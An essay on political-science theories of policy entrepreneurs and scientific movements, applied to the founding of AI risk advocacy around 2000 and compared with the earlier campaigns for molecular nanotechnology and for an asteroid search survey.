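# Policy entrepreneurs and the founding of organized AI risk advocacy around 2000

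## Kingdon's theory of policy entrepreneurs, and worry about machine intelligence before 2000

Organized advocacy about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) began around 2000. A few people, most of whom had no standing in computer science, founded institutes, coined terms, looked for donors and tried to persuade researchers that machines more capable than humans might one day do irreparable harm. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence opened in the United States in 2000, and the Future of Humanity Institute opened at the University of Oxford in 2005. By 2015 well-known scientists and wealthy donors had taken up the subject. It is still disputed how much of that was due to the founders and how much to progress in AI that they had no part in.

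Political scientists call advocates like these policy entrepreneurs and have studied them in other fields. John Kingdon (1984) popularized the idea in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, although Mintrom (2019) notes in *So you want to be a policy entrepreneur?* that Kingdon was not the first to use it. Kingdon wanted to know why federal officials took up some problems and passed over others that looked just as serious. Between 1976 and 1979, he and his assistants held 247 interviews about health and transport policy with people in and around the government.

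Kingdon set out to explain the agenda, the short list of problems that the people who allocate attention, money or authority take seriously at a given time. He doubted that events followed the order described in civics textbooks, in which officials notice a problem, civil servants work out the options, and the officials pick the best one. He borrowed from a 1972 paper on organizations by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who compared an occasion for decision to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have. People often have the solution first, perhaps because it protects their job or enlarges their department, and then look for a problem it might solve. Cohen, March and Olsen had treated problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision as four separate flows. Kingdon reduced these to three by combining participants and occasions into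 a single stream of politics, as Signé (2026) points out in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*.

### The problem, policy and politics streams

The problem stream is the process by which officials come to recognize something as a problem. People put up with many bad conditions, from the weather to untreatable illness. In this account, a condition becomes a problem only once people believe that somebody ought to do something about it. Sometimes they come to believe this because an indicator changes, as when highway deaths rise or the cost of a health programme jumps from one budget to the next. A focusing event, which is a sudden and visible event that draws attention to a problem, can have the same effect in a day. A plane crash is the standard example, and the bankruptcy of a large railroad is another. Officials also get feedback on existing programmes through evaluations, constituents'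 complaints and unexpected costs.

Even a major event such as a disaster may not hold attention on a crowded agenda unless it reinforces a worry "already in the back of people's minds", as Kingdon put it (quoted in Cairney and Zahariadis 2016, *Multiple streams analysis*). Later work by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, summarized by Signé, suggests that an event's effect on the agenda also depends partly on whether organized groups are ready to mobilize around it. Officials also rarely dwell on problems they think nobody can solve, so sustained attention to a problem may require that a solution already exists.

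Solutions come out of the policy stream, which moves much more slowly. Each area of policy has a community of specialists, such as researchers, congressional staff, budget analysts, academics and people who work for interest groups. Kingdon compared the ideas circulating among them to molecules in the "primeval soup" that biologists say preceded life. Ideas bump into each other, combine, become prominent and fade. Change comes more from new combinations of old ideas than from wholly new ones.

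Some ideas last and most do not, and the selection is not random. Cairney and Zahariadis take five criteria from the book:

- technical feasibility, or whether the proposal would work if someone carried it out;
- fit with the values of the specialists in the field;
- a tolerable cost, which often leaves advocates with a slimmed-down version of what they first wanted;
- acceptance by the public, or by whichever part of the public matters for the question;
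- a reasonable chance that elected decision makers will be receptive.

A proposal based on sound analysis can still fail any one of these criteria. A vague worry without a proposal can hardly meet the first.

The politics stream covers elections, changes of administration, turnover in Congress, interest group campaigns, and politicians' sense of the national mood. Changes in this stream have their own causes and depend little on the merits of any particular proposal. A bill that one administration would not consider can become viable under the next without any change to its text.

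### Softening up, and how it worked for airline deregulation

Much of the work in the policy stream consists of what Kingdon called softening up, the years of talks, papers and conversations that accustom a community to an idea before any decision on it is possible. An advocate suggests a proposal over lunch or in a paper, and specialists object to it. The advocate then amends it and tries again, perhaps in testimony at a hearing or in a bill that nobody expects to pass, and hears more objections. This process changes both the proposal and its audience. As Cairney (2018) observes in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, the participants may need softening up as much as the idea does. On this view, even a failed bill is useful because it makes the next one seem less strange.

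Kingdon followed the deregulation of American transport, among other changes, and the airlines are its clearest example. From 1938 a federal body, later known as the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which airlines could fly which interstate routes and what they could charge. The early critics of this system were economists, writing in journals that few politicians read. During the 1960s several of them argued that the rules kept fares high and protected inefficient companies. Their best evidence came from California, where the Board did not control airlines that flew only within the state. Passengers flying between Los Angeles and San Francisco paid roughly half what they paid on interstate routes of similar length.

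Over the following years the argument spread from universities to economists on government staffs. By the early 1970s most of the specialists agreed with it, but the law had not changed. In 1975 a Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy held hearings that brought the California fares to the attention of journalists and other senators, and President Gerald Ford's administration sent Congress its own bill, which did not pass. Most airlines and their unions objected, and people in small towns feared losing their flights. Supporters revised later drafts to subsidize service to small communities and remove the controls in stages. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter put Alfred Kahn, an economist who had written a standard work on regulation, in charge of the Board, and Kahn began loosening its rules. Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978.

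### Windows, coupling and the people who do it

The economists' case for deregulation in 1978 was much the same as it had been ten years earlier, but inflation had become a leading domestic worry and distrust of the federal government had grown. Advocates could present deregulation to one audience as a way to lower prices and to another as a way to cut back the federal government. Neither inflation nor the size of government was quite the problem the economists had started from.

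In Kingdon's theory, a policy window is a brief period in which a problem, a proposal and favourable politics can be joined, an act called coupling. Some windows open on a schedule, as when a law comes up for renewal, and others open without warning after an accident or an election. Cairney and Zahariadis stress that most windows close before anyone uses them. Cairney quotes Kingdon as saying that by the time a window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch", so advocates have to prepare years ahead for an occasion that may never come. One success can make the next one easier, an effect Kingdon called spillover. For example, Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, then both trucking and the railroads in 1980.

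Policy entrepreneurs do this preparing and joining. They may work inside or outside government, in elected office, in an interest group or in a research organization. Kingdon, in a passage quoted by Mintrom, defines them as people who are willing to put their own time, effort, good name and sometimes money into a cause "in the hope of a future return". The return need not be financial. It may be a policy they believe in, a better job, or the enjoyment of taking part. Kingdon also described them as "advocates for proposals or for the prominence of ideas", a phrase that Petridou, Sparf and colleagues quote in *Policy Entrepreneurs, Crises, and Policy Change*. The second half of that phrase means that a person can be a policy entrepreneur by getting others to take an idea seriously, without proposing a bill.

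Kingdon found that successful entrepreneurs had three qualities. They had a claim to a hearing, based on expertise, an ability to speak for others (as the head of a large interest group can), or a position of authority such as the chair of a committee. They had political connections or negotiating skill. They were also persistent, which he thought was probably the most important quality. Many people with expertise and good connections will not spend a decade giving the same talk and rewriting the same paper in response to objections. Kahn had a strong claim to a hearing because he was a leading expert on regulation and held the office responsible for it. Later researchers have identified similar qualities. According to Signé, Cairney and Zahariadis measure an entrepreneur's effectiveness by persistence, access to centres of power and skill at building coalitions. Mintrom lists ambition, social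 acuity, credibility, sociability and tenacity.

Policy entrepreneurship can be the work of a team or an organization. Mintrom describes a study of school choice in Minnesota, where outsiders who had developed the ideas worked closely with legislators who knew parliamentary procedure in detail. He also accepts that an organization can count as a policy entrepreneur if it consistently trains and supports staff who promote new policy. Both points are relevant to the events after 2000, when much of the work went into building institutes and the people with the ideas seldom had the connections.

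Kingdon's theory makes modest claims about how much an entrepreneur can accomplish. He compared entrepreneurs in the federal government to surfers waiting for a big wave, who can be ready for it and ride it well or badly but do not make it. Cairney, who draws on hundreds of later applications of the theory, finds that this holds for large political systems and less reliably for small ones. In a small country, a local government or a narrow subfield of policy, a determined individual can sometimes move the streams as well as wait for them, and Cairney compares such a person to Poseidon. Which picture suits the early advocates of AI risk depends on whether one takes their arena to have been a mailing list of a few dozen people or the much larger worldwide field of AI research.

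The theory has been applied far beyond Washington. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 studies that applied it between 2000 and 2014, covering at least 65 countries. Critics complain that the theory is loose, which is also what lets scholars apply it so widely. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis acknowledge that many applications have lacked rigour and that scholars use the same words for different things.

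### Machine intelligence before 2000

Worry about intelligent machines was old by then, but nobody was working to promote it. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine might act too fast for people to intervene, so they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it was the one they really wanted. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore build a better machine, which could build a still better one, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He added that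 the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Later writers call a machine of this kind a superintelligence, a hypothetical intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create one within thirty years. He called the event the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machines smarter than humans make change too fast to predict, and he thought human extinction was a possible outcome.

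None of the three founded an organization to pursue the matter. In the 1990s the people who discussed it most were transhumanists, who hold that humans should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. One group of them, the Extropians, had gathered in California around the philosopher Max More. They ran a magazine, conferences and an email list, on which members argued about life extension, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) and AI, mostly in a hopeful spirit. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, both took part in the list. There were ideas in the soup, then, and a small community to talk them over, but no organization anywhere had the risk from machine intelligence as its purpose. The main events that followed were these:

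- **2000:** Yudkowsky founds the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who supply the early money.
- **2001:** Yudkowsky publishes *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length attempt to describe a self-improving AI whose goals would stay beneficial to humans.
- **2002:** Bostrom publishes *Existential Risks*, a paper on threats of human extinction or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.
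- **2005:** The Future of Humanity Institute opens at Oxford with Bostrom as its director.
- **2008:** Oxford University Press publishes *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković and that includes a chapter by Yudkowsky on AI.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, which becomes a bestseller.

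## How the theory applies to a scientific agenda instead of a governmental one

Kingdon studied people who wanted a government to act. The early advocates of AI risk asked governments for very little. They wanted researchers to work on a problem and donors to fund the work, so they were trying to change a scientific agenda. Applying Kingdon's theory to them requires deciding what corresponds to a congressional committee, a bill and an election.

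### Kingdon's parts in a science

A science has an agenda in his sense because only a few of the questions researchers could pursue get money, journal space and doctoral students in any decade. Funders, journal editors, conference chairs, hiring committees and the senior researchers they all consult choose which questions those are. Most of them spend a few hours a week on these choices alongside their own work, and hardly any would call themselves decision makers.

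In science, the counterpart of a policy proposal is a research programme, a set of questions and methods for answering them. Kingdon's criteria for the survival of a proposal apply with small changes. A programme is technically feasible if a doctoral student could get a publishable result from it in three or four years. It also has to fit the field's idea of good work, and somebody has to be able to try it without spending too much money or risking too much of their reputation. The general public's approval matters much less than it does for a bill.

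Windows open when a new funder arrives, when a technical advance makes a neglected question look urgent or solvable, or when a post falls vacant and a department can hire in a different area. Something similar happened with neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Around 2000 most AI researchers thought other methods more promising, but Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and a few others kept working on them. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research gave the group a small programme of its own. Engineers were making faster graphics chips, mainly for video games, and another team was assembling, for its own purposes, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. By the time both were available, Hinton's group had a research programme ready to use them. In the 2012 contest based on that collection, each program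 had five guesses at what a photograph showed. A network built by Hinton and two students missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Within a few years most researchers in computer vision had switched to neural networks.

Advocates who make no progress with one audience can also try another. Cairney calls this venue shopping and notes that a sympathetic venue can spare them much of the softening up. In government, advocates might take a case about smoking from the trade ministry to the health ministry. People who cannot interest computer scientists can try philosophers, private donors or general readers without needing anyone's permission.

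### Where the translation fails

Congress voted to deregulate airlines on a specific date, but AI researchers' acceptance of neural networks has no such date, because hundreds of people decided separately, each about one grant, one paper or one hire. Anyone who claims that a subject has reached the agenda of a science therefore has to specify a measure. Possible measures include spending, papers at the leading conferences, advertised posts and statements by eminent people, and these can rise years apart.

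The lack of a vote helps newcomers in one respect. A bill needs a majority and its opponents can block it, but one rich donor can keep a research programme going for a decade even if nearly everyone else in the field considers it worthless, though the funding may not earn it their respect.

A science also has no elections. Cairney cites a quantitative study of Canadian politics in which Michael Howlett found that elections were the most frequent source of policy windows, and advocates can anticipate elections. Grant rounds and annual conferences are predictable too, but they don't bring in new leaders with promises to keep, and senior researchers retire one at a time. In a science, the politics stream is reduced to slow changes in prestige, mood and money, which are hard to plan for.

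The most serious mismatch is that a journal referee asks whether a claim is correct as well as whether it matters. A senator could vote to deregulate the airlines out of dislike for federal agencies, without any opinion of the economists' models. Cairney distinguishes uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that evidence can reduce, from ambiguity, which exists when people can understand the same problem in several ways. He thinks ambiguity matters more in policy, and that people settle it by framing and persuasion. An advocate in a science has to deal with both uncertainty and ambiguity. In 2000, people warning about AI risk had little evidence that computer scientists would have accepted, since the machines they worried about did not exist.

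Success is also harder to explain when a claim may be true, because researchers might come to accept a correct claim without an advocate once events make it plain. The sociologist Scott Frickel doubts that this happens often. In the interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), he called it a common but largely mistaken belief that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, the ideas that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances to support them. The interviewer, Luke Muehlhauser, was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (called the Singularity Institute until 2013), so at least one organized advocate of AI risk was by then interested in the sociology of such advocacy.

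Frickel's main example was climate change, where opponents of emissions cuts organized early and held off researchers who had better data. The example supports him less than he suggests, because those opponents blocked legislation but did not persuade climate scientists that the planet was not warming. Organization may influence which questions scientists study more than which conclusions they reach. The dispute over AI risk has been partly about which questions to study and partly about the conclusions.

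### Criticisms of the theory and the replies to them

Even Cairney, who thinks highly of the theory, complains that some scholars apply it loosely, without connecting its concepts to their findings. The vocabulary is part of the problem. Howlett, McConnell and Perl, in *Kingdon à la Carte*, warn against confusing a metaphor with a model and ask what exactly a stream is and whether one could run dry. A writer can look back at any success and identify three streams that met.

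Some scholars have responded by deriving hypotheses that a case could contradict. Cairney thinks this appeals only to specialists, and he proposes a clearer account of the theory that all its users could share. For disputed history, the hypotheses seem more useful, because a clear account can still be wrong. The hypotheses matter even more when the theory is extended to something Kingdon never studied.

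Another complaint, made by Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) in *Who Is a Stream?*, is that Kingdon put everyone concerned with a subject into one loosely defined community, whatever their role, and left it unclear who moves each stream. They assign a separate group to each. Experts who agree about the nature of a problem work in the problem stream. The policy stream contains "instrument constituencies", people attached to a particular tool who promote it for one problem after another. A network of academics, consultants and officials did this with emissions trading. Coalitions held together by political beliefs compete in the politics stream.

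*Framing the Problem* (Knaggård, 2013) draws a distinction that suits the AI case better. A policy entrepreneur joins a specific proposal to a problem, while a knowledge broker persuades people that a condition is a problem and that something should be done about it, without proposing a specific solution. Knaggård studied Swedish and international climate policy from 1975 to 2007 and found people who deliberately limited themselves to the broker's role. The most influential Swedish scientist was the meteorologist Bert Bolin, who had strong connections to the Social Democratic government and met officials and politicians on expert committees. She concluded that a broker needs time, access and credibility. The early advocates of AI risk had plenty of time but very little access or credibility. They also had no solution that anybody could have carried out, so for much of the period they were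 closer to knowledge brokers than to entrepreneurs in her narrower sense.

Knaggård defends Kingdon by reading his theory as one about roles, which the same person can adopt and drop, so a mixture of actors in one stream does not undermine it. This defense works less well in a very small community. Cairney cites research by Scott Robinson and Warren Eller on school policy in Texas, where the same key people were active in all three streams. Around 2000, the same handful of people described the danger from AI, proposed the remedy and asked for the money. It is implausible to treat their activities as three independent streams that happened to meet.

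Scholars may also recognize entrepreneurs only by their success. A historian starts with a policy that passed, finds somebody who had argued for it, and credits that person with persistence and skill. Someone equally persistent whose proposal failed is unlikely to get a case study. Mukherjee and Howlett touch on this difficulty when they ask how researchers are to identify the entrepreneurs in each stream. The objection doesn't apply to Kingdon's definition, which depends on what people invest, whether or not they succeed, but it often applies to how scholars select cases. The best remedy is to study people who made the same investment without success, and people who gave the same warning without investing much in it.

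### Two rival models

Political scientists who study expert advice often begin with the people who receive it. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*, argues that officials who face a technical problem they do not understand turn to an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognized expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy requires. Its members share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. Officials tend to carry on out of habit until a crisis or shock sends them looking for help. The experts then interpret the problem for them, and keep their influence if they establish themselves in government departments or international bodies. Protection of the ozone layer is one of the cases in the special issue.

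Credentials are central to this account. Haas observes that professional pedigrees keep other people out of the community and limit their influence on the debate. He also argues that an epistemic community differs from an interest group because its members would withdraw from the policy debate if they met evidence that undermined their causal beliefs. In whaling, for example, he counts the whale biologists as an epistemic community, but not the industry's managers or the environmental lobby.

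If AI risk had followed this model, someone in authority would have begun by asking for advice, the advisers would have been established AI researchers who already agreed with each other, and self-taught writers would have had little effect. In 2000, computer scientists did not agree that there was a danger, and no government was asking for advice. The model may fit later years better, after eminent researchers had accepted the problem, but it does little to explain how experts come to agree. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that the concept had hardly developed since the special issue and that most research had confined it to groups of scientists.

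How new ideas get established among experts is the subject of Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*. They model change in a discipline on social movements. A scientific or intellectual movement, in their definition, is a collective effort to pursue a research programme that other people in the field resist. They examined failed movements as well as successful ones and offered four generalizations:

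- A movement is more likely to arise when high-status people are dissatisfied with the main tendencies of their field.
- It is more likely to succeed when it can get resources such as jobs, funding and prestige.
- Its chances improve with access to places, such as laboratories, conferences and graduate departments, where members have sustained contact with possible recruits.
- Its success depends on members presenting their ideas in ways that connect with what people in the field already care about.

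In *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (Understanding Society, 2014), the philosopher Daniel Little says he thinks "general theory" is too grand a name for this theory. He would call it a set of generalizations about helpful conditions, with little detail on how particular institutions and networks produce their effects. The generalizations are still specific enough that a case could be evidence against them.

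The founders of AI risk advocacy count against the theory's claim that high-status people are more likely to start a scientific movement. Yudkowsky was twenty and had no degree when he co-founded the Singularity Institute. Bostrom had only just finished his doctorate, in philosophy, and had no standing among AI researchers. According to *R5* (2023), a reader's notes on the article, Frickel and Gross reason that breaking with the mainstream puts a career at risk and that eminent people can best withstand that risk. The same reasoning may explain the exception, since people with no career in a field can say publicly what a junior lecturer would keep quiet about. But they also have no laboratory, no students and no assured audience, so outsiders might be well placed to start a movement yet struggle to get it into the discipline.

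Frickel and Gross could reply that they wrote about likelihoods, which one exception does not refute. They could also date the movement from the arrival of high-status AI researchers and treat the earlier years as pressure from a social movement outside the universities. Frickel told Muehlhauser that Mikaila Arthur had extended the theory in 2009 to cover outside movements of this kind. But redating the movement would make the theory true by definition unless they also made a claim that could turn out to be false, such as that very little changed inside AI research until those researchers joined.

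### Four tests

All these models allow for the influence of both the advocates and changed conditions, meaning developments that the advocates did not cause. Four questions help to determine how much each contributed.

1. Did the advocates persist before there was an audience? Dated papers, financial accounts and mailing-list posts can show who was spending time and money on the subject when it brought them little in return. This identifies entrepreneurs by what they put in, whatever happened afterwards. It cannot show that their work had any effect.

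2. Did their terms and arguments appear in later uptake? A coined term is fairly easy to trace, and a researcher or donor who used one probably got it from the advocates, directly or at second hand. A shared argument is weaker evidence, because Wiener and Good had published versions of the main ones by 1965 and other people could work them out again. The absence of a term proves little, since a cautious newcomer might adopt the idea and avoid the vocabulary.

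3. Did uptake follow their contacts? Contributors to Haas's special issue compared countries where an expert community was active with countries where none was, and a similar comparison is possible between individuals. The advocates probably made a difference if the scientists and donors who took up AI risk had earlier met them, worked with them or read them, while similar people without such contact stayed uninterested. The order of events needs care, because some people seek out advocates when they are already worried.

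4. Did uptake wait for an outside change? Suppose the advocates made much the same case for ten years to little response, and attention then rose soon after a technical advance or the arrival of a wealthy donor. The change would explain the timing, but the advocates might still have been necessary. Kingdon would expect this pattern even where an entrepreneur mattered a great deal, because somebody must have a proposal ready when the window opens. Much stronger evidence against the advocates' importance would be a group of researchers with no link to them who responded to the same advance by defining the same problem and starting the same work.

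## Two earlier campaigns: molecular nanotechnology and asteroid impacts

Two groups had already tried to make scientists and officials prepare for a catastrophe that nobody had ever seen. A small number of astronomers and planetary scientists wanted a search for asteroids that might hit the Earth, and they got a government survey. The American engineer Eric Drexler promoted machines that would build things atom by atom, and warned that they could also cause destruction on a huge scale. The US government went on to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on nanotechnology, a word Drexler had made famous, but almost none of it went to the machines he had in mind. Some of the first advocates of AI risk knew Drexler's circle personally.

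### Drexler and the Foresight Institute

Drexler first published the idea in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981. Living cells already contain molecular machines, such as the ribosome, which builds proteins by linking amino acids in the order that genes specify. Drexler proposed that engineers learn to design new proteins, combine them into simple machines, and use those machines to make better ones out of tougher materials. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers, he called the eventual product an assembler. It would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where the designer wanted. With enough assemblers, people could make almost any object that the laws of physics allow. Drexler expected cheap manufacturing, the repair of damaged cells and even the revival of people frozen after death. One chapter was about AI, which he thought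 would eventually do engineering design far faster than people could.

Drexler warned that an assembler able to build almost anything could also build copies of itself. In his example, each assembler takes a thousand seconds to make a copy, so their number doubles in that time. A single machine would become about 69 billion in ten hours, and in less than two days, if the raw materials lasted, the copies would outweigh the Earth. Drexler called this the "gray goo problem". He also worried that governments might build replicating weapons on purpose.

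The year the book came out, Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute in California with Christine Peterson, then his wife, to prepare the public for nanotechnology and its dangers. From 1989 the institute ran technical conferences. It also held weekend gatherings for its supporters, where donors, programmers and people interested in space, life extension or AI could talk with researchers and each other. Drexler earned a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1991 and turned his thesis into *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book with calculations of how fast molecular gears could run and how often heat would make an assembler misplace a molecule.

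Foresight held a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999 to draft safety guidelines, and published a version of them in June 2000. The drafters asked developers not to build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. They also wanted any replicating machine to depend on an artificial fuel or component not found in nature, and its design to prevent copying errors from accumulating into something like evolution. Biologists had adopted similar voluntary rules for genetic engineering in the 1970s, but those rules covered experiments they could already do. Nobody could build an assembler in 2000, so the Foresight guidelines had no immediate application. Kingdon's theory still suggests a reason to write them then, because a proposal has to exist before a policy window opens.

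### The chemists and the national programme

Chemists were the scientists best placed to judge whether an assembler could work, and many of them thought it could not. The best known of these critics was Richard Smalley of Rice University, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes. He made two objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. The first was that a chemical reaction involves every atom in the immediate neighbourhood, so an assembler would need many tiny manipulators to control them all, and these, being made of atoms themselves, would be too thick to fit in the space. The second was that an atom that bonded to a manipulator might not come off at the right moment.

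Drexler replied in open letters that he had never proposed fingers that pick up single atoms. Enzymes and ribosomes work without them, he wrote, and his assembler would position reactive molecules so that they combined through ordinary chemistry. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between Drexler and Smalley on 1 December 2003. Smalley accepted that enzymes work, but said that they work in water and so cannot make steel or a silicon crystal. He asked what chemistry Drexler's machines would use if they worked without water. Drexler answered that machinery could position molecules as a factory positions parts. Smalley said that pushing two molecules together does not make them react in the desired way, and accused Drexler and his followers of frightening children with stories of self-copying robots.

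Neither man had an experiment that settled the matter, but the burden of proof was on Drexler, because he was claiming that something unprecedented was possible. In a footnote to *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) quotes the journalist Ed Regis, who thought that Drexler's critics had perhaps landed "a decisive one-two punch" that December.

The chronology makes that unlikely. The National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, dates from 2000, under President Bill Clinton. Muehlhauser himself writes that President George W. Bush created it in 2003 and that Drexler was largely excluded from it. But the American Institute of Physics (2000) reported that Clinton's initiative would give six agencies $495 million in the 2001 budget year, and a National Academies panel reviewed the programme in *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002). The Congressional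 Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015) also dates it to 2000. In December 2003 Bush signed a law that put the existing programme into statute. The mistake may come from the programme's own website, where *Nanotechnology 101* credits the launch to Clinton but then describes the 2003 law as legislation "creating" the initiative.

According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *History*, staff from several agencies began to meet in November 1996, became an official working group in September 1998, and finished the first draft of a plan in August 1999, after workshops with scientists from universities, companies and government. The programme had therefore taken shape more than four years before the exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*, so Smalley's letters cannot have kept Drexler out of it. The letters also appeared too late to affect the law, which Congress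 passed in November. The House of Representatives had earlier passed a bill that included a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final text replaced this with a study of molecular self-assembly, a process chemists already used, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. Smalley may still have influenced that text, since he had been making his case since 2001.

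A National Research Council committee published the study in 2006. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately Drexler's kind of manufacturing system would work, and recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. The committee was less critical than Smalley had been, but its report had little effect.

The case also shows that the spread of an advocate's vocabulary can be misleading evidence of influence. Drexler did more than anyone to make "nanotechnology" a familiar term, but officials and chemists then applied it to fine particles, coatings and new materials, and the money went to those. Shared vocabulary is better evidence when the people using it are also working on the advocate's problem.

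### Muehlhauser's diagnosis

By 2017 Muehlhauser had moved from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organization. He studied how older fields had grown, partly because Open Philanthropy's staff were thinking about how to build up research on risks from AI. He found the same pattern in molecular nanotechnology and cryonics, both of which had grown very slowly.

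Early advocates in both fields wrote for the public and courted journalists before they had done much technical work. This irritated chemists and cryobiologists (who study the effects of cold on living tissue), because ideas with no experimental backing were getting more attention than their own results. Some of them also suspected, wrongly, that the publicity had brought in a lot of money. The advocates made things worse by speaking dismissively of the sciences from which they needed recruits. The scientists then shut them out. Cryobiologists, for example, changed the bylaws of their professional society to exclude cryonicists and threatened to boycott the only company that sold suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser warns that these details come from a history by a possibly biased cryonicist, and he gives no comparable list for nanotechnology.

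The pattern fits Drexler only roughly, because he did not neglect technical work. His first paper came out five years before his popular book, and *Nanosystems* came out six years after it. But this work was theoretical, and chemists wanted a demonstration.

Muehlhauser also allows that doubts about whether assemblers could be built, or frozen people revived, may fully explain the slow growth of nanotechnology and cryonics, and he is very uncertain whether the advocates' conduct made much difference. The two cases cannot settle the question, because in both the advocates antagonized scientists in neighbouring fields and also made claims that those scientists had good reason to doubt. Even if Drexler had been more tactful and published only in chemistry journals, he would still have had to explain how an assembler could make steel. To separate the two explanations, one would want to see how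 much resistance met a campaign whose central claim was sound and whose advocates were respected scientists.

### The asteroid survey

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and the chemists Frank Asaro and Helen Michel reported that a thin layer of clay dating from the extinction of the dinosaurs contained far more iridium than the rock around it. Iridium is rare in the Earth's crust and much more common in meteorites, so they proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres across had hit the Earth and caused the extinction. About ten years later geologists identified the crater, buried under the coast of Mexico. Morrison (2005), in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids*, puts the energy of the impact at 100 million megatons of TNT. He considers the revolutionary part of the Alvarez work to be the discovery that an object with about a billionth of the Earth's mass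 could redirect the evolution of life.

David Morrison, a NASA astronomer, was one of the campaign's leaders. In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres across passed within 700,000 kilometres of the Earth, and astronomers noticed it only after it had gone by. According to Johnson's *Preparing for Planetary Defense* (1995), in 1990 members of Congress had NASA hold two workshops, one on finding such objects and one on stopping them. Morrison chaired the first. Its report, *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), took its name from a novel by Arthur C. Clarke and proposed a network of six new telescopes to look for asteroids more than a kilometre across.

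The campaign's most useful argument was a calculation by Morrison and another astronomer, Clark Chapman, who multiplied how often impacts of each size happen by how many people they would kill. Small impacts are frequent but mostly harmless, and an impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens only once in tens or hundreds of millions of years. The greatest danger comes from asteroids around 2 kilometres across, which are just large enough to fill the atmosphere with dust and ruin harvests worldwide. In *Nature* in January 1994, Chapman and Morrison put the chance of such an impact in the next century at 1 in 10,000.

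Morrison later gave the frequency as once or twice in a million years. If an impact happened twice in a million years and killed half of humanity each time, each person's annual risk of dying that way would be one in a million. Morrison gives about the same figure and compares it to the risk of a return trip on a commercial airliner. He puts the annual risk from impacts too small to cause a global disaster at about one in 100 million. He cautions that these are long-run averages, since in almost every lifetime nobody dies of an impact.

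In the mid-1990s, Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro set a rough threshold for global catastrophe at an asteroid diameter of 1.5 kilometres and an energy of 100,000 megatons, with more than a billion deaths. Morrison preferred 2 kilometres and about a million megatons. The tenfold disagreement about energy made little practical difference, because the same telescopes would find asteroids of either size.

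Astronomers still faced ridicule. Scientific American, in *Are We Doing Enough to Protect Earth from Asteroids?*, describes a "giggle factor" that plagued the subject and says that officials began to pay more attention after the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter in July 1994. Jupiter's gravity had already pulled the comet apart, and amateurs and professionals watched through telescopes as the fragments struck over several days. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, in *The Big Wham*, described hotspots as large as the Earth and thought the event had made an impression on the public. During the week of the impacts, the House science committee voted to have NASA plan a catalogue of large asteroids and comets.

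The comet was a focusing event much as Kingdon described, with a proposal already two years old and experts ready to explain it. In 1995 a NASA team under Gene Shoemaker, one of the comet's discoverers, showed that modest telescopes with modern electronic detectors were enough for the search, and suggested finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids larger than 1 kilometre within ten years. NASA did not adopt that goal until 1998, four years after the comet. A false alarm about a possible collision that March and two Hollywood films about impacts, released in May and July, also drew attention to the subject.

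The astronomers also got less than they had asked for. Instead of six new telescopes, the survey used existing ones, mainly two that belonged to the Air Force, and NASA spent about $3 million a year on it. Halfway through the decade, by Morrison's count, the survey had found nearly 60 per cent of an estimated 1,100 large asteroids, and none of the known ones threatened the Earth for the next several centuries. NASA reported in 2011 that the survey had passed 90 per cent, about three years late.

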